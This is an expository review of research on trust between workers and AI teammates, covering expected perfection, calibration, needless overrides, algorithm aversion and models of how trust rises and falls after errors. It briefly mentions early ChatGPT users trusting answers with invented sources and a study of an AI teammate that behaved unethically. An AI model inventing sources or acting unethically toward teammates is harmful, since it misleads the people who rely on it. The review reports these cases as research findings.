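# Trust between workers and AI in mixed teams: expected perfection, communication and human override

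## What does it mean to trust an AI colleague?

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work towards a shared goal, each doing part of the work. A radiologist who reads scans alongside a diagnostic model is in such a team. So is a software group whose chat channel includes an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps of a task by itself. Research on these teams grew out of older studies of automation in aircraft, ships and factories, where operators sometimes failed to step in when a system was failing or refused to use one that worked. Researchers have since often studied the role of trust in both mistakes.

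One hypothesis about what goes wrong consists of four linked claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. A worker expects the AI to make no mistakes (psychologists call the belief behind this the perfect automation schema).
2. For that reason the worker communicates less with it than with a human colleague.
3. At the AI's first visible error, the worker's trust drops sharply.
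4. The worker then overrides the AI needlessly, taking over work that it was doing correctly.

Suppose a developer hands bug fixes to a coding assistant, assuming it will work out whatever it needs, and never mentions that the billing module stores dates in an unusual format. A fix goes out with days and months swapped. From then on the developer rewrites the assistant's fixes by hand, although most of the discarded ones would have passed every test. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar developer who checks more carefully after some wrong outputs, then eases off as the assistant proves reliable again. Both examples are illustrations rather than data, and they differ in whether the developer's trust recovers.

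The account also implies that people who expect perfection will check an AI too little before they first see it fail and interfere too much afterwards. Evidence that people follow an AI blindly therefore counts against the account only if those people have already seen the AI fail.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on another party when they could lose something if that party lets them down. The definition goes back to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who wrote about people in organisations in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* and made vulnerability central to trust. They argued that predictability is not enough, since employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news and, for that reason, not trust the boss with it. Lee and See applied the concept to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They treat trust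 as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something.

Both definitions are hard to reconcile with the idea of a flawless AI. Mayer and colleagues adopt the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between confidence, in which a person never considers the alternatives, and trust, in which the person sees the risk and goes ahead anyway. By that standard, a worker who believed an AI could not err would not be trusting it. Someone who has weighed the risk and someone who has never thought about it may give the same high rating when a questionnaire asks "how much do you trust this system?"

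Reliance is a behaviour, either following the AI's output or leaving it to act. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts an automated system but lacks the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also have to rely on a system they trust little. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because it was socially easier to approach. A drop in someone's trust score therefore does not by itself show that they will override the AI, so loss of trust and needless overriding need to be measured separately.

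Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the AI performs on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust, and they give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined their potential benefits. Lee and See also describe the specificity of trust, which is how closely it is tied to a particular function or moment. A coding assistant that writes good tests but poor database migrations deserves more trust with tests than with migrations. A developer who discards all the assistant's fixes after it makes one date error has let a fault in one function lower their trust in all of them.

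The benefits of calibrating trust are less settled than its popularity suggests. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets out a strict definition, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness caused it, so reaching the right level by luck does not count. It also notes that researchers measure calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, typically by varying a system's trustworthiness and recording how much people rely on it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites conflicting results on whether calibration improves performance. Knowing where the machine is weak is of little use if the person tends to fail on the same cases.

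### What trust rests on

Two lists dominate the field. Mayer and colleagues hold that people judge a colleague's trustworthiness on three grounds:

- **Ability:** the skills that count in a specific domain. A gifted analyst may earn trust with a spreadsheet and none with an important customer.
- **Benevolence:** the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any selfish profit motive.
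- **Integrity:** adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

Lee and See base trust in machines on performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far, and corresponds to ability. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation, which they match to integrity. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. It replaces benevolence, because any good intentions belong to the designers.

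The lists suggest why one error might do so much damage. Lee and See argue that trust resting on a single ground is fragile, and that trust built on an understanding of the other party's motives survives better than trust built only on reliable performance. Behavioural experiments reviewed by Chen and colleagues indicate that people can keep relying on a capable human partner who makes occasional mistakes, but withdraw quickly at signs of deception. A worker usually knows a human colleague's motives and standards as well as their track record. With an AI, the worker may have little more than the track record to go on, and an error damages that record. Trust would then fall sharply even among workers who never thought the AI perfect, so a sharp fall cannot by itself confirm the first link of the account.

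The older literature doesn't clearly show whether workers judge AI on performance alone. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that many automation studies examined only whether the system could do the job.

### Four outcomes of one decision

Overriding an AI means replacing, blocking or taking over its decision or action. Whether that was wise depends on whether the AI was right, so there are four possible outcomes, in which a person either overrides the AI or doesn't, and the AI is either right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme in an experiment with 240 people, who each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI gave its verdict on every car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. The percentages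 below are shares of all decisions.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows** | Correct adherence: 54.2% | Detrimental adherence: 15.3% |
| **Person overrides** | Detrimental override: 20.8% | Corrective override: 9.7% |

Detrimental adherence is over-reliance, and detrimental override is under-reliance. An unnecessary override is any override where the AI's own output would have been at least as good. The term is slightly broader than detrimental override because it also covers work with no single right answer.

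About two-thirds of the overrides in this experiment were mistakes. The participants showed some judgement, since they overrode about 39% of the AI's wrong verdicts and about 28% of its right ones. But right verdicts were three times as common as wrong ones, so mistaken overrides outnumbered useful ones. As an AI becomes more accurate, the share of overrides that are mistakes grows unless people also become more selective. A raw count of overrides is therefore a poor measure of anyone's attitude to AI.

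Mishra and colleagues tried to raise trust by replacing the AI's bare verdict with a display that assessed the photographs and the specifications separately and explained each assessment. Participants then correctly followed the AI in 58.0% of all decisions, up from 50.8%, but correctly overrode it in 8.9%, down from 10.9%. They followed the AI more often without getting better at telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

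The table also doesn't distinguish people who relied on the AI's correct verdict from those who would have reached it anyway. Many researchers address this by asking for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) then records whether the person switches when the two answers differ and exactly one is right. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step design of this sort. It measures reliance more cleanly, but few workplaces make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

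### Advising, acting alongside and working under supervision

The term "human-AI team" covers arrangements that have little in common. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 53 experimental papers and sorted most of them into five types according to how the team members depended on one another, divided roles, led and communicated. They doubt that findings carry over freely from one type to another. A simpler division into three types is enough for the account under test.

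In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. The used-car experiment is one example. Another is a guard who compares a face with a record and accepts or rejects a recognition system's recommendation. In 18 of the 54 studies in those papers, the human's job was to accept or reject a recommendation. Overriding the AI takes almost no effort in this arrangement, because the person just chooses the other answer. People also often have no way to tell the AI anything, so many advice experiments cannot test whether people communicate less with an AI.

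In some teams, the AI acts at the same time as its human teammates. Researchers have studied this in video games such as *Overcooked*, where a human and an AI share a kitchen, and in simulated missions where people and an AI take reconnaissance photographs together. Teammates have to share information as they work, and failing to do so does harm. To override the AI, a person has to do its part as well as their own, often within seconds. The National Academies consider reliance a reasonable measure of trust when roles are fixed and narrow. For genuine teamwork, they recommend measures of cooperation, such as whether a member gives up some individual benefit for the good of the team.

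When a person supervises an AI agent, the work goes ahead unless someone stops it, the supervisor sees only part of it, and an error may surface long after the step that caused it. Overriding the agent means interrupting it, undoing what it did or withdrawing its permissions. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that a large technology company placed in more than 20 of its teams for five months. The agent had a good deal of freedom and could file bug reports and schedule meetings without anyone asking. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams and found a sense that an agent should earn its autonomy step by step. In this setting, trust determines how much the agent is allowed to do, a question that hardly comes up when an AI only gives advice.

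### Experiments with a hidden human

In Wizard-of-Oz experiments on AI teammates, participants believe they are working with an AI, but their teammate is actually a hidden person. This method let researchers study AI teammates before anyone could build convincing ones, and it is still useful for isolating the effect of participants' beliefs. If the same hidden person behaves identically with everyone, but half the participants are told they are working with an AI and half with a human, any difference in how the two groups talk must come from what they believe they are talking to.

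The main weakness of Wizard-of-Oz studies is that the hidden person is not an AI. People pick up hints and repair misunderstandings without noticing, and their errors are either human ones or scripted. A language model can handle a hard request and then fail an easy one in the same confident tone. These studies are therefore better evidence of what people expect from an AI and how they talk to it than of how they react to real systems' mistakes. Mishra and colleagues took a middle course by collecting real verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beforehand and then choosing cases to set the error rate. Their participants saw genuine AI errors but could not talk to the system that made them.

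The artificial settings of this research are a wider problem. Qadri and colleagues observe that team members are often strangers who meet for a single session and won't work together again.

### Tool or teammate?

Not everyone accepts that an AI can be a colleague. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "teammate" leads designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently, and that it obscures human responsibility. The researcher Sarkar goes further and finds the phrase "human-AI collaboration" inconsistent with what people normally mean by collaboration. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), which reviews the debate, reports that the view of AI as a tool has many adherents but is not the majority position, and that critics object to the examples its supporters use. According to *What's in a Name?* (2026), use of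 the word "teammate" has spread faster than evidence about its effects.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one. Ten researchers argued this in a conceptual paper, with no new experiments, at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026. According to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the research centre of two of the researchers, they ask separately what tasks an AI can perform, whether the people around it treat it as a colleague, and which duties an organisation should give it. The answers can differ. For example, an agent may do a colleague's work, and people may greet it in the chat as one of the team, while humans remain fully accountable for its mistakes.

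A study led by Emma Wiles of Boston University shows why the separation is useful. Managers caught 18% fewer errors when they believed that work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot, according to ISPR's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026). The business magazine SUCCESS reports that the work was identical in every case, so the label changed only how managers saw the AI and gave them no reason to check the work less. It also reports that 31% of the 1,261 managers in Wiles's survey said they already present AI as a teammate.

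## Do people expect AI to be flawless?

The idea that people expect machines to be perfect is older than language models. Psychologists working with the US Army wanted to know why people sometimes refuse help from a computer that does a job better than they do. The psychologists came to suspect these people had expected too much of the computer.

### Fourteen errors in 200 pictures

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a task in which students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and had to say which ones contained a camouflaged soldier. About half did. The researchers promised some students the help of a "contrast detector", a computer routine that scanned each picture for signs of a person, and promised others the previous participant's answers. They told both groups that this help would not be perfect, and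 the students then guessed how many errors to expect from it. On average, they guessed 14 for the machine and 46 for the person.

Those guesses amount to 93% accuracy for the machine and 77% for the person. Participants expected far fewer errors from the machine, but they still expected it to make 14. The warning may have lowered their guesses, so the experiment doesn't show what people assume without one. Dzindolet and colleagues also acknowledge earlier research in which people started out with a low opinion of automation.

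High expectations did not lead the students to rely on the detector. In one version of the task, they saw the detector's answers only after giving their own. They then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons, at 50 cents for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen pictures. Among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

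Three later experiments, with nearly 275 students at Cameron University, compared human and automated helpers. The students favoured the automated helper in questionnaires, but in their choices they were more likely to reject good help from a machine than from a person. The researchers explained this contradiction by assuming that the students held a perfect automation schema.

A schema is a ready-made mental picture that fills in what a person doesn't know. The schema for automation combines high expectations, the belief that automated systems hardly ever make errors, with all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system either works or is broken. Together these beliefs predict that people will lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. People expect colleagues to make mistakes, but a machine's error surprises them, and someone who thinks in all-or-none terms concludes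 that the machine is useless.

The researchers inferred this belief from a gap between what students said and what they chose, and had no way of measuring it. Some students also relied on themselves for reasons that had little to do with errors, such as feeling that they should earn the reward through their own work. In one experiment, 44% of those with a human helper and 17% of those with an automated one gave a reason of this kind.

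### Does a machine's mistake cost more?

The best-known evidence that people expect AI to be flawless comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first study, participants played the part of a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past applicants had done, using information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. One group first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was, a second made 15 forecasts and saw their own errors, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten cases would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

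The model did better than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Even those who had seen it beat the human were less likely to bet on it, although in one of the four studies that made this comparison the difference could have been due to chance. The pattern also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

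Confidence showed the same uneven pattern. Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that allowed the comparison. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5, and those who had watched it rated theirs at 2.5. Watching the human lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies, even though the human made larger errors.

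The participants' own predictions cast some doubt on the schema as an explanation, although the results so far seem to fit it. The table compares what people expected before seeing any results with how the model and the humans actually did. The two rows on airline passengers come from the largest study, and the success rates in the last row are calculated from the bonuses each method would have earned.

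| | Expected of model | Model's result | Expected of self | Own result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right, out of 50 states | 30.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Average miss, in ranks | 5.1 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Student forecasts within 5 percentiles | 47% | 18% | 37% | 14% |

People overestimated how often the model would be exactly right by a factor of five, and how often they would be exactly right themselves by a factor of almost eight. Even the highest of these expectations fell well short of perfection. People also expected the model's average error to be slightly larger than it was.

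The loss of confidence was also partly a correction. In the admissions task, people who had watched the model expected 28% of its forecasts to come within five percentiles, a much more accurate estimate than 47%. They went wrong in comparing the model with themselves. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own still thought the model was more accurate (37% against 32%), but were among the least likely to bet on it.

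Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which hints at another explanation. Someone who believes this would treat a person's error as part of learning and a model's error as a permanent defect. They would then forgive the person more readily, even if they never thought the model was perfect.

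These studies also differ from the workplace hypothesis, which concerns an AI that does good work and then errs once. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them visibly inaccurate. The model's forecasts of students' results, for example, were off by about 23 percentiles on average. Rejecting a forecaster after repeated errors is different from giving up on a coding assistant after one swapped date.

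### When people trust the human more to begin with

Three experiments came closer to testing the effect of a single error. Each had between 268 and 281 participants, who made decisions about loans, simulated X-ray scans or containers in a simulated chemical plant after seeing a recommendation. The researchers told them the recommendation came from an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Half the participants saw one obviously wrong recommendation, and the rest saw only correct ones.

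People trusted the human most in all three tasks. In the X-ray task, average trust was 83 for the human expert, 70 for the conventional system and 66 for the AI. An error in that task lowered trust, but no more for the machines than for the human. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use the title's term to mean that people trust an AI less than a human expert throughout, and that trust in both falls after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way.

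The word "expert" probably explains much of the conflict with the older results. In the soldier task, the human helper was the previous participant, another student looking at the same pictures. In the forecasting studies, the human forecaster was the participant or someone like them. A machine easily looks impressive next to an amateur, but workers tend to compare an AI with an experienced colleague, and that comparison favours the colleague. The students mentioned earlier who trusted human experts more than AI fit the same pattern. One weakness of the three experiments is that we can't tell how many participants believed what they were told about the source of the advice.

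The same experiments cast doubt on a common argument for the schema. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is, and suggests that they may give its errors too much weight because they expected perfection. In the loan task, however, people who had seen no errors still rated their helper only 86% reliable, so disappointment over errors cannot explain their low rating. The rating also did not depend on whether the helper was a human or a machine.

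In a building task at Delft University of Technology, people lost more trust in a human teammate than in a robot after each made a mistake. For a master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) had 40 people build figures from toy blocks by following a teammate's spoken instructions. Half worked with a person who followed a script, and half with Navel, a robot with human-like features. In the second of three rounds, the teammate gave instructions that contained a deliberate mistake and then admitted it. Guo had expected the robot to lose more trust. The table gives average ratings before and after the mistake.

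| | Human before | Human after | Robot before | Robot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 5.94 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.42 |
| Competence | 6.32 | 4.31 | 6.19 | 4.39 |
| Benevolence | 5.39 | 5.22 | 3.36 | 4.54 |
| Willingness to depend | 6.10 | 4.35 | 4.71 | 4.34 |

Overall trust fell by about 1.3 points for the human and 0.3 for the robot. People had thought the two teammates about equally competent and lowered both competence ratings by roughly two points after the mistake, so most of the difference came from other changes. They were much more willing to depend on the human at first, but equally willing to depend on either afterward. The robot's benevolence rating also rose, perhaps because it had just admitted its error.

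These results are compatible with the idea that trust falls furthest where people expected most, since participants had expected more of the human. But the study is small. Guo recruited participants aged 18 to 27 through personal contacts and considered their availability when assigning them to groups, and friends and a sister played the human teammate. A robot that talks and gestures is also very different from an agent in a chat channel. Still, the equal fall in competence ratings is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to dismiss machines after one mistake.

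### A belief that some people hold

Perhaps most people judge machines much as they judge colleagues, while some expect perfection and react badly when they don't get it. An average can hide such a minority, so researchers needed to measure the schema in individuals.

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire for this purpose. Later researchers call it Merritt and colleagues' scale, after another co-author. It has separate questions for high expectations and for all-or-none thinking. In two studies, people filled it in, worked with automated aids that made errors, and reported how much they trusted the aids.

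The two halves of the schema, high expectations of machines and all-or-none thinking (the belief that one error makes a machine worthless), were only weakly related. All-or-none thinking was associated with a loss of trust after errors, but high expectations were not. Huber and colleagues concluded that the two might be separate things and that all-or-none thinking was the better measure of the schema.

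That is a problem for the explanation being tested, which attributes the fall in trust to the expectation of perfection. Two developers may both expect their coding assistant to get nearly everything right. When it gets a date wrong, one concludes that it is bad with dates and the other that it can't be trusted with code. They interpret the error differently, and a survey that measured only how accurate they expect the assistant to be would miss this difference.

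Three other studies found that people with high expectations of automation trusted a system more, but that all-or-none thinking was unrelated to trust. Two used a simulation of people working with a robot, and the third surveyed F-16 pilots about a system that automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground when it is about to crash. These studies measured how much people trusted a system, while Huber and colleagues measured how far trust fell after errors. Both sets of results could be right if people's expectations set their initial level of trust and their all-or-none thinking determines how far it falls.

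Gibson, Capiola and colleagues point out that the questionnaire had poor internal consistency, so answers to questions meant to capture the same belief did not agree well with one another. Such noise can hide a real relationship, so the failure to find a link between all-or-none thinking and the pilots' trust is not strong evidence that none exists. In 2022 they published a revised scale with new questions. Its consistency was acceptable in both of their studies, but it was only about as good as the old scale at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they would endorse its use.

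### Expectations of language models

Most of this evidence concerns systems that participants had never used before. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* argues that the schema operates in exactly these cases, with people commonly assuming that a machine is perfect if they have neither watched it work nor seen data about it. Its example is ChatGPT, whose early users trusted answers that later proved to contain invented sources. The paper also suggests that these users trusted ChatGPT because they stood to gain a great deal from a tool that worked. They could therefore have accepted its answers without believing that it was never wrong.

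*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, sorted people's reactions to three kinds of error. One was hallucination, where the chatbot invents something. In about 20% of responses to this error, people accepted that AI can make mistakes, and in the same share they said their trust would depend on how it performed in future. People expressed distrust in about 18% of responses and expected to change how they used AI in 15%. A response could fit more than one category.

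All-or-none thinking would lead people to distrust a chatbot after an error, but fewer than one response in five expressed distrust. After an ordinary factual error, only 9% did, and 12% even blamed the user's own input or behaviour. When the chatbot gave a biased answer, 40% of responses described the error as minor and 19% as major. *Who's Sorry Now* recorded reactions after the errors, so it doesn't show how accurate people had expected the chatbot to be. Its participants were also reacting to a chatbot with which they shared no project or deadline.

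Familiarity with errors may not last. Dietvorst and colleagues recall the 2012 US presidential election, when the statistician Nate Silver's model called all 50 states correctly and journalists who had been arguing about such models celebrated it. A worker who has gone months without seeing an assistant fail might come to expect perfection, even after starting out sceptical. This learned expectation would differ from the schema, which people are supposed to already hold on their first day.

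### General, personal or tied to the task?

People's trust in their helper clearly depended on the task. They rated the helper 85% reliable with loans, 77% with X-rays and 75% in the chemical plant, although detecting things in images seems a more natural job for a machine. One error lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical plant tasks but had no clear effect in the loan task. The researchers suspected that people forgive less when they imagine worse consequences. The task affected how people reacted to the error more than whether the helper was a human or a machine.

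Expectations also depended on what people wanted from the machine. When asked to imagine applying for a loan themselves, participants in the loan experiment preferred being assessed by an AI or a conventional system to being assessed by a human. They may have expected the machine to be fairer but the human expert to give better advice.

This evidence suggests that people don't generally expect machines to be flawless. They often expect a machine to beat an amateur, and they overestimate how often any forecaster will be exactly right, but they expect some errors and usually trust an expert more than a machine. There is better evidence that all-or-none thinking is a trait of some people, who are likely to lose the most trust when an AI errs.

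## How does trust in an AI teammate grow and fall?

Most researchers measure trust in a machine once, with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Two workers may give the same rating even though one has been gaining trust for weeks and the other is rapidly losing it. This makes it hard to test the claim that trust drops sharply at an AI's first visible error, because researchers would need to know what an ordinary drop looks like to tell whether this one is unusually sharp.

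### A model of trust over time

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) offers a way to estimate the size of an ordinary drop in trust. It builds on three patterns from earlier experiments: a person's trust depends strongly on its level a moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as the person keeps using the same system.

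Their model has two running totals for each person. The first, *a*, represents evidence that the system works, and the second, *b*, represents evidence that it doesn't. Trust is then a number between 0 and 1:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

This is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger amount to *b*. Both values start above zero, to represent what people have assumed, heard or learned from similar systems before the first task.

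Suppose a success adds 1 and a failure adds 5. One user starts with *a* = 19 and *b* = 1, and another starts with *a* = 14 and *b* = 6. The system fails on its first task.

| | Higher start | Lower start |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the failure | 19/20 = 0.95 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Trust after the failure | 19/25 = 0.76 | 14/25 = 0.56 |
| Fall | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Successes in a row needed to recover | 95 | 12 |

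Both users follow the same rule and lose exactly a fifth of their trust, so the user who started higher loses more, even though neither holds any special belief about machines. A researcher who looked only at the size of the fall might mistake this for evidence of the perfect automation schema. A larger fall supports the schema only if it is larger than we would expect from the starting level.

Trust recovers much more slowly for the user who started higher, because each success raises trust less as trust approaches 1. Months later, this user's trust could still be well below its starting level, even if they have not turned against the system.

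Trust that a worker assumes on the first day is also more fragile than the same amount of trust built up over 100 tasks. If the system had begun with 100 successes, the second user's trust would have risen from 0.70 to 0.95, where the first user began. A failure at that point would have lowered it by only 0.04, because one failure has little effect after a long record of successes.

In the model, the schema's high expectations raise the starting level of trust, while its all-or-none thinking corresponds to an unusually large failure weight. With a failure weight of 40, the second user's trust would fall from 0.70 to 0.23, even with modest expectations. High expectations can protect trust if the person holds them firmly enough. Someone who started with *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 0 would still have a trust level of 0.995 after a failure with a weight of 5. This fits the questionnaire studies by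 Huber and colleagues, which linked the loss of trust after errors to all-or-none thinking but not to high expectations.

If a system's reliability stays constant, trust in the model eventually settles at a level that depends only on that reliability and the two weights. With a weight of 1 for successes and 5 for failures, trust settles at 0.64 for a system that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.95 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. Trust stays below the success rate in both cases because failures weigh more, which is sensible when failures are expensive. For example, one fix that swaps the days and months on customers' bills could easily cost more than five good fixes save.

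### An hour with four drones

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. The participants steered four drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats, and could see only one task at a time. An automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable reported danger. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust ratings from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and one more every ten trials. Their model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because all three were given only the detector's record of successes and failures, while one of the older models normally also uses the person's actions, such as stepping in.

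For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did. Trust usually fluctuated early in the session and then settled, so a first failure could lower it substantially where a later one did not. Most participants also started with a favourable view of the drones, but they had already done eight practice trials with the detector, so their starting level of trust was not quite their level before any contact.

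Not everyone followed this course. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The Bayesian decision makers behaved roughly as the model predicts. Oscillators' trust rose and fell far more than the detector's record could explain, and disbelievers' trust stayed low throughout. Four people reported almost no trust from beginning to end. An account that starts from expected perfection does not explain their distrust, although they might well override a system needlessly.

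The drone mission was also simpler than most work with AI. The detector's ability never changed, each of its answers was either right or wrong, and participants learned which immediately. A coding assistant may improve when its developer releases a new version, making part of its track record out of date. Its user may also discover mistakes weeks later, after counting them as successes.

### Which errors cost the most?

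The model treats all failures alike, but people may not. One theory is that errors on easy tasks damage trust the most, because people who see a system fail at something simple will doubt that it can do anything harder. In separate studies by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, participants thought a system was less accurate if it had failed at an easy task than at a hard one, which supports the first step of this reasoning.

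This matters more with generative AI, which can fail at surprisingly easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly. A random price decided whether each bid succeeded, and successful bidders paid that price instead of their bid, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

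More failures led to lower bids, but bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). Easy-task errors did lower people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them, so here too an attitude changed without a matching change in behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task ones, possibly because they had fewer examples of strange AI failures to compare these with.

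The bids also show how mildly people reacted to errors in general.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of an attempt at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the reward by the success rate that participants had seen. It leaves out the effort of writing a description and the risk of writing a bad one, which may explain why all the bids were lower than these values. Between the first row and the last, the value of an attempt fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. If people gave up on a tool once it proved imperfect, they would have bid close to nothing in all three groups. But no group saw a flawless tool, so the experiment can't show how much the first error lowered bids.

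### Early errors, late errors and severe ones

In the beta model, the order of successes and failures affects trust along the way but not its final level. If a system gets 13 tasks right and one wrong, the user whose trust started at 0.95 ends at 0.84 whether the failure came first or last. An early failure lowers trust more but leaves time for it to recover.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, ran an experiment that happens to test this prediction. They asked 364 people to imagine screening images for a military security team or for a social media platform used by children. An AI classified 14 images and made either no mistakes or one false alarm, in which it flagged something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm was minor or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point. Participants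 then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the AI made a severe error on the last image, compared with 3.35 when the error there was minor. The difference came mainly from the military task, and Freel and colleagues found no significant differences between conditions in the social media task. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." When the error came first, people often forgave it after the AI got everything else right, although those in the military task tended to stay wary if the error was severe.

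The low rating after a late, severe error suggests that recent events count for more than the beta model allows. The evidence is not strong, though, because the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors. They also cite conflicting earlier results with robots: in one study, failures at the end of a task damaged trust the most, while in another, severe errors at the beginning did.

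Participants in this experiment rated their trust only once, right after the last image. Those who saw a late error had no chance to watch the AI recover, so their low ratings may not have lasted. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, even an AI teammate that behaved unethically regained its first-mission level of trust by the third mission.

### Confidently wrong

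An AI's errors may also do more harm when it presents them with confidence. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, report earlier experiments that varied an image classifier's accuracy and stated confidence. Novices trusted the classifier least, did worst at the task and took longest to decide when it was often wrong but highly confident.

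In their own experiment, Harris and colleagues tested what happens when a classifier signals doubt about its mistakes. They showed 130 people grids of 15 animal pictures that a model had labelled as cats or dogs. Five labels in each grid were wrong, and a yellow border marked each of them as low-confidence. Half the participants saw wrong labels on cats and dogs, which the model was supposed to recognise. The rest saw them on other animals, such as squirrels, which the model could not label correctly.

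People who saw the AI make mistakes with squirrels thought they understood better how it worked, but they didn't think it performed any better and were no more willing to rely on it. They also corrected its mistakes faster but caught fewer of them. An understandable error may therefore make people feel they understand a system better without making them better at supervising it.

### Puzzling moves in Hanabi

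Participants in these experiments could usually tell whether the AI was right. But teammates often have to judge a move before anyone knows how it will turn out, and a good move may look like a mistake. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, made one of its best moves, and commentators thought it was a blunder. MIT Lincoln Laboratory points out that people may admire such a move in an opponent but are less likely to celebrate it in a teammate.

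The laboratory's researchers studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build five coloured stacks of cards numbered 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn they play a card, discard one or use a hint to tell their partner which of the partner's cards share a colour or number. Hints are scarce, so a player has to work out why their partner gave a particular hint at that moment.

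Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two bots. One followed hand-written rules. The other had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and keeps those that earn the most points. Its developers had optimised it for playing with unfamiliar partners. Participants did not know which bot was which, so prejudice against learned AI can't explain the result.

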